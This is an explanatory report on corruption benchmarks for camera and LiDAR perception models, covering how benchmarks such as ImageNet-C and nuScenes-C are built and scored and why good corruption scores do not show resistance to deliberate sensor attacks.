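# Corruption benchmarks for image and point-cloud perception, and why they do not measure resistance to intentional attacks

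## Corrupted sensor data, accidental and intentional

A corruption benchmark measures how much worse a computer vision model performs when researchers degrade its test data, for example by adding fog to photographs, deleting points from laser scans or blanking out one of a car's cameras. The aim is to learn how the model will perform outside the laboratory, where it rains and lenses get dirty. People can also degrade sensor data to do harm, for example to make a self-driving car overlook an obstacle. In both cases, bad data makes the model fail. Whether a good score on a corruption benchmark is also evidence of safety against attackers depends on how the sensors work and on what the scores average over.

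### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier takes in one image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and outputs one label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the photo collection used in much of this research, the list has 1,000 labels, including toucan and pelican. The label identifies the main thing in the picture but not its position.

3D detection is a harder task. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes the usual version for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The detector takes in a point cloud, the set of 3D points from the laser scan, and outputs a list of oriented boxes. Each box has a position and size in metres, a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses this list. If a pedestrian is missing from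 the list, nothing in it will cause the planner to brake for them.

### How a camera and a LiDAR form their data

A camera is a passive sensor whose lens focuses incoming light onto a chip, which measures brightness and colour at each pixel. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical set-up from the driving dataset of the same name, with six cameras around the car, each taking 12 images a second at 1600 × 900 pixels. Such images are good for recognising objects because they capture edges, colours and lettering, but they do not record distance. A small car nearby and a large one further off can fill the same pixels, so a detector that has only images must estimate depth.

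A LiDAR makes its own light. It sends out a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times the echo. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the distance (in air) as

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\Delta t,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ the time between pulse and echo. The half is there because the light travels out and back. For a car 10 m away the round trip takes about 67 billionths of a second. Distance and direction together fix one point in space, and the sensor repeats this while it sweeps its beams around. The LiDAR in nuScenes has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and records up to 1.4 million points a second.

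Not every lidar pulse yields a point. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) analyses a common design in which the clock registers an echo only if it pushes the detector's voltage over a threshold. Sunlight adds noise to that voltage, so the threshold must be well above the noise. Guo sets it at five times the noise's standard deviation. An echo that only just reaches this level registers half the time. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, and rain, fog, snow and dust scatter and absorb the light on the way out and back. Caesar and colleagues found up to 12,000 points on an object 3 m away and at most about 100 on one at 80 m.

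A LiDAR scan can be missing points even when nothing is broken. The point cloud lists only the returns that came back, so it shows the detector where points are missing but not why.

Cameras and LiDAR have different weaknesses, so many vehicles carry both and combine their data with a fusion model. One method labels each LiDAR point with the class that the camera image suggests at that spot. Another converts both kinds of data into a shared map seen from above. Deniz and Koçyiğit's simpler system checks whether the cameras show an object of the same class in the same place as each box from a LiDAR detector, and lowers the box's confidence if they do not. In their survey *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) list noise interference among fusion's limitations.

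### Scoring a detector

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the predicted and reference boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the predicted box for a 4.5 m long car is the right size but sits half a metre too far forward, the boxes share 4 m of length and together cover 5 m, so the IoU is 0.8. An error of a full metre lowers the IoU to about 0.64, below the threshold of 0.7 that researchers often set for vehicles.

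Matching boxes by IoU penalises small position errors heavily when the object is small. A box that misses a pedestrian by slightly more than the pedestrian's width has an IoU of zero, the same as a box across the street. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground plane, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

After matching come two ratios, which *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) writes out in their standard form:

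$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of false boxes and $FN$ the number of objects the detector missed. Suppose a street has ten cars. With a high confidence threshold, the detector might find six of them and report no false boxes, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. With a lower threshold, it might find nine and report three false boxes, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9. Varying the threshold over its whole range traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision (AP) for cars. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes and, in nuScenes, over the four distance limits. A higher mAP is better. The LiDAR detector that Deniz and Koçyiğit used scored 0.596 on nuScenes, and their camera check raised that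 to 0.630.

Readers cannot tell from an mAP of 0.6 which objects the detector missed. The part of nuScenes that researchers usually report results on contains roughly 122,000 labelled objects within scoring range. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has two labelled frames per second, so a particular parked car accounts for at most about 40 of those labels. A detector could miss that car in every frame and its score would barely drop.

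### One parked car, two causes

In this report, a corruption is any change to sensor data between the scene and the model that makes the data a worse record of the scene. A common corruption (many papers say "natural corruption") arises without an adversary, like fog, sensor noise or a dropped video frame. An attacker-induced corruption is one that somebody causes on purpose to make the model fail. The two differ by definition in their cause, but the resulting data may look the same.

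A self-driving car is driving down a city street. A parked car ahead juts slightly into its lane, and most of the points on that parked car disappear from the LiDAR scan.

When a van pulls in front of a car on a wet road, its spray can degrade the car's sensor data. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, measured this effect using a spray machine mounted on an ordinary car. In one test, the spraying car stood 10 m in front of the sensors. One LiDAR's average point count fell from 2,015 in clear conditions to 1,001 in coarse spray and 128 in fine spray, with the fine spray causing a 94% loss. The detector's AP for the vehicle, at an IoU of 0.5, fell from 1.0 to 0.178 in fine spray. Most of the degradation came from a film of water on the sensor's cover, but water in the air alone can also partly hide a car. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024),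 in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, counted 757 points on the front end of a stationary car 10 m away, and between 274 and 325 through water mist.

Spray can also add points. Walz and colleagues tested a second LiDAR, whose whole housing spins and flings the water off. It recorded more points in fine spray than in clear air (5,480 against 4,993) because the droplets sent back echoes of their own. When the test car drove behind the car producing the spray, the detector drew boxes around nonexistent objects in this clutter. Wet roads are also common, occurring about 100 times a year in North America and Europe by the team's estimate, compared with 12 for dense fog.

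In the other version, an attacker suppresses the LiDAR returns from the parked car. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulate the effect of such an attack on recorded drives. They track one vehicle from scan to scan and delete 90 to 100% of the points in a sector centred on it. The sector is between 10 and 60 degrees wide, and points outside it are unchanged. The deletions occur in windows of 32 scans, about 3.2 seconds, separated by unaltered windows of the same length. The simulated attack is also partly random, since on each scan it takes effect with a probability that depends on the distance to the target.

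In a single scan, accidental and intentional point loss can look nearly the same where the car stands, with few or no points remaining. Any ability that helps a detector with one should help with the other, such as recognising a car from a handful of points or remembering that a car was there a second ago. For missing points, this is a reasonable argument for expecting a corruption score to give some indication of resistance to attacks.

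Spray and the attack in *ATLAS* differ outside that spot. Spray affects whatever is behind the water. It also blurs the camera image, and a water film on the sensor thins out much of the scan, so even a crude count of returns would be enough to detect a problem. The attack removes one vehicle. With a 10-degree sector, about 97% of the horizontal view is untouched, and the scan as a whole looks normal.

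The camera can still see the parked car in that case, but whether this helps depends on the fusion model. The camera check that Deniz and Koçyiğit built can only keep or lower the confidence of boxes that the LiDAR detector has already produced, so it cannot recover a car that has no LiDAR box. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, removing LiDAR points can lead to a collision only if LiDAR dominates the fusion and the attacker sustains the removal at close range.

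Accidental and intentional disturbances differ more in when they happen than in how long they last. Walz and colleagues found that spray blocked the camera for one to four seconds, and the *ATLAS* windows last 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 44 m. Spray arrives when a vehicle happens to pull in, and usually nothing is in the lane at that moment, but an attacker can wait until the car is close to an obstacle.

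An attacker who finds a weakness can also exploit it repeatedly, against the same target or another vehicle that runs the same detector. Spray that hides a car one day does not make spray more likely to hide a car the next. A failure that is too rare to matter when it happens by chance may therefore become frequent when someone causes it deliberately.

### Threat models and adversarial examples

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the parked car, following Zhang and colleagues, the threat model might assume that the attacker does not know the detector's design, weights or training data, and has only public information about the sensor. The attacker can remove most points within one sector for a few seconds at a time. The attacker's goal is to prevent any predicted box from overlapping the parked car with an IoU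 of 0.7 or more. Changing any of these conditions changes the problem. Spray has no threat model because there is no attacker, and its frequency and strength are enough to describe it.

Deleting a car from a point cloud is an attack, but it differs from the best-known kind in machine learning, the adversarial example. For images, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a clean image with a small distortion crafted to confuse a classifier. The distortion may be too faint for a person to notice, and it works because the attacker fitted it to the model. Deleting a car is a large change that is not fitted to any model, so a defence against adversarial examples does not necessarily protect against it.

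### How research split in two

During the 2010s, most work on robustness in computer vision concerned adversarial examples. The earliest paper on them that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite is by Szegedy and colleagues, from 2014. Within a few years, many authors used "robustness" to mean only robustness to this kind of attack. Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, had concentrated on street noise and background chatter because these are always present and still cause errors.

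A smaller group of vision researchers studied everyday image degradation and found that blur and noise alone made networks perform far worse than people. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this into a standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet photographs. They stated explicitly that it measures average performance, not the worst case an adversary could construct. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) still divides the literature into work on adversarial attacks and work on changed conditions, and places its own benchmark in the second group.

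Benchmarks for point clouds followed from 2022. The first covered single objects. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) explains that these could not test a detector, because each example contains the points of one object and no surrounding scene to search. It presents a benchmark for LiDAR detectors instead. A few months earlier, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) had presented a toolkit that degrades both LiDAR and camera data in existing driving datasets. The toolkit leaves the reference boxes unchanged, because a sensor malfunction does not change where objects are. Reusing the boxes makes such benchmarks cheap, and Song and colleagues say that so many researchers simulate bad data because collecting large amounts of it on real roads is expensive.

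The most widely used suite since then has 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR. It was still in use in 2026, when *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reported its robustness results on two of the suite's datasets, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. According to Zhang and colleagues, these benchmarks leave attacks on the sensors largely unexplored. A detector that keeps most of its mAP under all 27 corruptions has therefore not been shown to resist an attacker, who can pick the car and the moment and try more than once.

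## How a corruption benchmark is built and scored

Nearly all corruption benchmarks follow the pattern of ImageNet-C. Researchers write a program to imitate each kind of corruption, then run it at a few strengths on every sample in a clean, labeled test set. They test a model that has not trained on these corruptions and average the results.

### From one test set to 75

The clean data for ImageNet-C are ImageNet's validation images, which classifiers do not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruption types in four groups:

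- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 degraded copies of the validation set. The programs vary the corruption within a severity where possible, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

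The original labels still apply as long as the object remains recognisable. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) inspected their corrupted point clouds to make sure that, for example, an aeroplane still looked like an aeroplane. Their benchmark, ModelNet40-C, applies the ImageNet-C recipe to ModelNet40, a set of about 12,300 computer-designed objects in 40 classes.

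A severity is a setting in a program, and most severities have no physical unit. The fog and snow in *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for fusion models, are exceptions. *MultiCorrupt* gives its three fog levels as visibilities of about 300, 150 and 50 m, and its snow levels as 5, 35 and 70 mm an hour. But its mildest setting for thinning out a LiDAR scan deletes 70% of the points. Xie and colleagues simulate camera failure by blanking two, four or five of a car's six cameras. Sun and colleagues found no natural scale for occlusion, so they replaced the five severities with five viewing angles. Severity 3 can therefore be mild for one corruption and drastic for another, and a designer who picks harsher settings will get lower scores from the same model.

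The weighting of the corruption types is another choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

In words, this is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ after a corruption $c$, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the world. The benchmark only approximates this, because all 15 types count equally in the final score. Walz and colleagues estimate that wet roads are about eight times as common as dense fog, but an equally weighted average does not reflect such differences. ImageNet-C is useful for comparing classifiers, but its scores do not predict how often a classifier will fail in use.

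### Keeping the corruptions out of training

People handle unfamiliar image corruptions well, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how well classifiers do. Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other images, but they should avoid training on the benchmark's own corruptions and must say so if they do. They may use other distortions, such as uniform noise, and routine steps such as cropping and mirroring. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning models, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

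The rule against training on the test corruptions exists because a network trained on them can score well and still fail on unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

Later benchmarks differ on whether models may train on corruptions similar to those in the test. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) forbids it for its benchmark, ModelNet-C, which also uses ModelNet40. Even the random rescaling that is standard in training stays outside the range of rescaling used in the test. Sun and colleagues, whose benchmark has nearly the same name and the same base data, allow training on similar corruptions if researchers disclose it.

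The rule against training on the test corruptions has largely stopped working for models that train on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million web images for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. A model trained on such a collection has therefore seen corruptions like those in the test, even if nobody intended it. They also found that scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off across recent models. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. It separated nine web-trained models much more clearly. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks of this kind.

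Some researchers also deliberately train on the test corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* describes a fusion model whose image encoder was pretrained on all the corruption types in the suite later used to test it. The model's AP for cars in simulated rain was 86.81 with this pretraining and 56.76 with a general-purpose encoder. Some of the gain may come from the driving photographs also used in pretraining. The higher score reflects performance on familiar corruptions, so it is hard to compare with the scores of detectors trained only on clean data.

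### Corruption error

Scoring starts with the top-1 error, the share of images that a classifier labels wrongly. Let $\bar{E}_c(f)$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabels 56.5% of images averaged over the five levels of brightness, and 92.3% under impulse noise. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's errors by AlexNet's:

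$$CE_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, mislabels about 46.6% of JPEG-compressed images, and AlexNet mislabels 60.7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77% for JPEG compression. Its mCE, the average over all 15 corruption types, is 76.7%. This score is relative to AlexNet, so it is not the share of images that ResNet-50 mislabels. That share averages about 61%, calculated by multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's error rates, which average about 79%.

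ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean images, where its error is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A low mCE may therefore belong to a classifier that is simply better at everything. The relative mCE is meant to remove this advantage by subtracting each network's clean error, $E_0$, first:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)-E_0(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_0(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

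JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error by 22.7 points and AlexNet's by 17.2, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 132. Averaged over all corruption types, the increases are about 37 and 35 points, and ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than AlexNet because its error on clean images is almost 20 points lower, but its relative mCE is no lower because corruption adds at least as many points to its error. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

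That conclusion depends on counting the decline in percentage points, which puts accurate classifiers at a disadvantage. If a corruption were so strong that every network got every image wrong, AlexNet would lose 56.5 points and ResNet-50 would lose 76.1, so ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of 135 although both had failed completely. The same published figures favour ResNet-50 if the measure is the share of correct answers each network keeps, which is about 51% for ResNet-50 and 37% for AlexNet. Later networks improved on both original measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger design, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

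### Stability from frame to frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier changes its mind when an image changes slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it tilts, brightens or gathers snow. There are ten kinds in all. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps from one frame to the next. If the classifier's label changes at $k_i$ of the steps in sequence $i$, its flip probability over $m$ sequences of one kind is the share of all steps that bring a change:

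$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$ For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate (mFR). A companion measure tracks how much the classifier's five most likely labels change places.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its label at 15.6% of the steps as the image gradually changed size, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet. Networks can also rank differently on stability than on corruption robustness. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8). The flip rate is meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure, because it ignores whether the label is correct and would give a perfect score to a classifier that assigned every image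 the same label.

### Scoring detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suite of 27 corruptions for driving data and applied it to the validation sets of three driving datasets to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Four types concern weather, ten the sensors, three motion, eight the objects and two the alignment between camera and LiDAR, and each type has five severities. Some types affect a single sensor. Those that affect both must change the two consistently, so that a car stretched in the point cloud is also stretched in the image.

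KITTI-C has only 24 corruption types. It omits two because KITTI does not include the timestamps and vehicle positions they need, and a third, which narrows the LiDAR's field of view, because KITTI has labelled boxes only in front of the car.

Dong and colleagues average the AP over the set $C$ of corruption types and the five severities, and express the loss as a share of the detector's own clean score, the relative corruption error (RCE):

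$$AP_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}AP_{c,s}, \qquad RCE = \frac{AP_{\text{clean}}-AP_{\text{cor}}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}.$$

PV-RCNN, a LiDAR-only detector, has an AP of 84.39 for cars of moderate difficulty on clean KITTI data and an average AP of 72.59 under corruption. The loss is 11.80 points, or about 14% of its clean AP.

RCE needs no baseline detector, unlike the similarly named relative corruption error for classifiers. Other papers report the share of its clean score that a detector keeps under corruption. Xie and colleagues call this the resilience rate, and Beemelmanns and colleagues call it the resistance ability. An RCE of 14% corresponds to a resilience rate of 86%. Xie and colleagues also compute an mCE, using one minus the detection score as the error and DETR3D, a camera-only detector, as the baseline.

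### Averages over different corruptions

The averages for different kinds of detector are not comparable, as Dong and colleagues warn, because they cover different corruptions. For example, they leave out camera noise for LiDAR-only models because it cannot affect a detector without a camera. On KITTI-C, the average covers 19 corruption types for LiDAR-only detectors, 12 for camera-only detectors and all 24 for fusion models.

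The choice of corruption types can change a detector's average substantially. Only eight of the 19 corruption types used to test PV-RCNN also apply to camera-only detectors. Averaging over just those eight lowers its AP under corruption from 72.59 to 65.3 and raises its RCE from 14% to about 23%, because most of the 11 types that affect only LiDAR are mild. On nuScenes-C, the same restriction lowers the RCE of CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, from 16% to about 14%, because two of the excluded corruptions are very damaging. No fixed correction would therefore make the averages comparable.

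A fair comparison between kinds of detector has to treat each corruption type separately. Even then, the same corruption may degrade two sensors for a fusion model but only one for a LiDAR-only model.

### The main benchmarks

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers LiDAR-only models, both detectors and segmentation models (which give every point a class label). *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests fusion models on ten single corruptions and on six combinations that each pair a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. The combinations matter because most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, while a real car can meet bad weather and a faulty sensor on the same drive.

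| Benchmark | Source | Task | Base dataset | Types | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Image classification | ImageNet | 15 | 5 |
| ModelNet40-C | Sun and colleagues | Point-cloud classification | ModelNet40 | 15 | 5 |
| ModelNet-C | Ren and colleagues | Point-cloud classification | ModelNet40 | 7 | 5 |
| KITTI-C | Dong and colleagues | 3D detection | KITTI | 24 | 5 |
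| nuScenes-C | Dong and colleagues | 3D detection | nuScenes | 27 | 5 |
| Waymo-C | Dong and colleagues | 3D detection | Waymo Open | 27 | 5 |
| Robo3D | Kong and colleagues | LiDAR detection and segmentation | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | 8 | 3 |
| RoboBEV | Xie and colleagues | Mainly camera-based detection, mapping, depth and occupancy | nuScenes | 8 | 3 |
| MultiCorrupt | Beemelmanns and colleagues | Fusion detection | nuScenes | 10 | 3 |
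| MSC-Bench | Hao and colleagues | Fusion detection and map building | nuScenes | 16 | 3 |

Three benchmarks share the name nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues use it for their 27 types of camera and LiDAR corruption, Xie and colleagues for the eight camera corruptions of RoboBEV, and Kong and colleagues for the nuScenes part of Robo3D, which has eight LiDAR corruptions. Two benchmarks are also named KITTI-C, one of which is part of Robo3D.

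Confusing the two benchmarks called nuScenes-C leads to large errors. DETR3D loses 46% of its mAP on Dong and colleagues' version. On Xie and colleagues' version, it loses 29% of its nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in the position, size, orientation and speed of the boxes. The two figures are based on different corruptions, severities and scores. Readers cannot interpret a result "on nuScenes-C" unless the paper identifies which benchmark it used.

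### The link with clean accuracy

Models that do well on clean data usually do well on corrupted data too. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that gains in clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. Dong and colleagues found a high correlation between clean and corrupted AP, and Xie and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between mCE and the clean detection score.

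A detector's score under corruption equals its clean score multiplied by the share of that score it keeps. The three LiDAR-only detectors that Dong and colleagues tested on nuScenes-C have clean mAPs between 28 and 59, but each loses between 13% and 16% of its clean score under corruption. Because these losses are so similar, the detectors rank in the same order under corruption as on clean data.

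Detectors with higher clean scores do not reliably keep a larger share of those scores under corruption. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Sparse4D, a newer camera-only detector, had a clean NDS of 0.544, compared with 0.422 for DETR3D. Sparse4D kept 55% of its score under corruption and DETR3D kept 71%, so both ended up at about 0.30. Kong and colleagues saw a similar pattern for LiDAR, where better models had lower corruption errors but flat or falling resilience rates.

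Hao and colleagues found no strong correlation between clean performance and robustness. But they measured robustness as the share of its clean score that a model kept under corruption, and their six fusion models had very similar clean scores, with NDS from 69 to 74. Is-Fusion had the highest, 74.0, and kept 62% of it on average, while CMT had 72.9 and kept 67%.

Clean accuracy separates weak models from strong ones on corruption benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to which of several similarly accurate models will handle corruption better. This is also true of the best image models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet for the image encoder SigLIP 2 and 88.4% for DINOv3. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, SigLIP 2 scores 30.0 and DINOv3 scores 19.6.

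### Current use

Researchers still rely on these test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026), a paper on making networks more robust, reports mCE on ImageNet-C alongside several newer sets of corruptions. It also tests object detection and image segmentation with the 15 original corruption types.

Not all papers follow the 2019 scoring rules. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies models that keep learning during the test, reports ImageNet-C results only at severity 5, as is common in that field. Such scores should be lower than an average over all five levels.

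*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses mCE on small-image versions of the benchmark, but with a ResNet-18 baseline instead of AlexNet and an average over 19 corruption types, the original 15 plus four more. The choice of baseline doesn't affect which of two models does better on a single corruption, but it can change their order on mCE, because types on which the baseline makes fewer errors get more weight in the average.

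## Digital noise, blur and compression

Eleven of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C imitate faults in the camera, the glass in front of it or the stored image file. The library yamle includes an adapted copy of the code that generates them, and the table gives that copy's mildest and strongest settings for full-size images. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the physical causes, but name none for elastic stretching.

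| Corruption | Physical cause | What the severity sets | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Light arrives in separate particles | Particles per fully bright pixel | 60 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Share of values replaced | 3% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Radius of the blur | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
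| Glass blur | Frosted glass | How far pixels can move per swap | 1 pixel | 4 pixels |
| Motion blur | Fast-moving camera | Spread along the streak | 3 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Zoom blur | Camera rushing toward the object | Largest enlargement | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Contrast | Lighting, colour of the object | Share of contrast kept | 40% | 5% |
| Elastic | None given | Several settings at once | – | – |
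| Pixelation | Enlarging a small image | Width before enlarging | 60% | 25% |
| JPEG | Compressed storage | JPEG quality setting | 25 | 7 |

### Noise

The code first scales every colour value $x$ to lie between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise then adds a separate random number to each value:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + \sigma z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The five severity levels use $\sigma$ values of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At the highest level, a mid-grey value has about a 19% chance of being clipped to 0 or 1.

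Impulse noise leaves most values alone and destroys the rest:

$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

The severity sets $p$. The code treats a pixel's three colour values separately, which produces coloured specks. At level 5, where $p = 0.27$, about 61% of pixels have at least one replaced value.

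Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts particles of light. For each value $x$, the program draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda x$ and divides it by $\lambda$. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$ before clipping, so bright areas get more noise and pure black stays black. A higher severity means a smaller $\lambda$, as if the camera had collected less light.

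Averaged over the five levels, ResNet-50 mislabels about 77% of images with impulse noise, compared with 24% of clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Multigrid networks, which process an image at several resolutions at once, handle noise noticeably better than ResNets. They suggest that the coarse view makes the network less sensitive to errors in single pixels.

### Blur, contrast and compression

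Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it, which covers about 300 pixels at level 5. Motion blur averages along a line at a random angle. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, which smears the edges of the picture more than the centre. Glass blur smooths the image slightly, swaps pixels with random neighbours and smooths it again. ResNet-50 improved less over AlexNet on glass blur than on any of the other 14 corruptions, with a corruption error of 89.

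The contrast program moves every colour value toward the image's average for that colour channel. Pixelation shrinks the image, to a sixteenth of its original pixel count at level 5, and then enlarges it again. The JPEG program saves the image at low quality.

The name "elastic stretching" covers two different distortions. In yamle's settings, levels 1 and 2 mostly skew the whole picture and bend it in broad waves. Levels 3 to 5 nearly preserve its overall shape and add fine ripples, so level 3 is not a stronger version of level 2.

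Some of these distortions still lower the scores of recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 corruption types and measures each loss relative to how much the image contributes to the model's score. This adjusts for questions that a model can answer from the text alone. On one question set, MMBench, the largest losses were 65.6% for strong upsampling (enlarging the image), 53.8% for strong elastic stretching and 24.7% for strong zoom blur. None of the six most damaging settings was a noise corruption.

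Network architecture also affects sensitivity to blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Tu and colleagues, who found a strong effect when they tested 84 versions of CLIP, a widely used type of image encoder. It also cites Geirhos and colleagues' explanation that blur harms vision models because it removes the fine detail that makes up texture, which the models rely on heavily.

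Each of the 11 functions takes only an image, its size and a severity, so none uses information about the model or the object's location. Defocus blur, zoom blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression always turn the same image into the same result at a given severity. The noise functions draw a new random number for every colour value, and the other three draw random displacements or a random angle. The noise is as likely to hit the sky as the toucan, and nothing in the code steers the classifier toward a particular wrong answer. An attacker can target the object and steer the classifier toward a chosen answer, which is why a deliberate change can do much more harm than random noise of the same size.

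### Noise on LiDAR coordinates

A point cloud consists mainly of positions, so the LiDAR counterpart of pixel noise moves the points. Dong and colleagues add random offsets to the coordinates to imitate errors in the measured distance:

$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is a point's position and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ its random offset. The suite has Gaussian, uniform and impulse versions, and a higher severity means stronger noise. This is a simplification, because a real ranging error moves a point only toward the sensor or away from it, while noise on all the coordinates also moves it sideways. The suite also has local versions that disturb only the points inside the labelled boxes. These do depend on where the objects are, but they treat all objects alike and ignore the model.

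The table shows the effect of Gaussian noise on nuScenes-C, as mAP in percent.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Noise on images | Noise on coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 23.86 | 3.96 | – |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.65 | 15.04 | – |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.69 | – | 19.41 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | – | 45.79 |
| FUTR3D | Both | 64.17 | 54.96 | 58.94 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.38 | 64.52 | 55.10 |
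| BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 64.44 | 60.64 |

FCOS3D loses 83% of its clean score and BEVFormer 64%, but CenterPoint loses only 23%. CenterPoint loses even less under the other kinds of coordinate noise, with an mAP of 56.12 under uniform noise and 57.67 under impulse noise.

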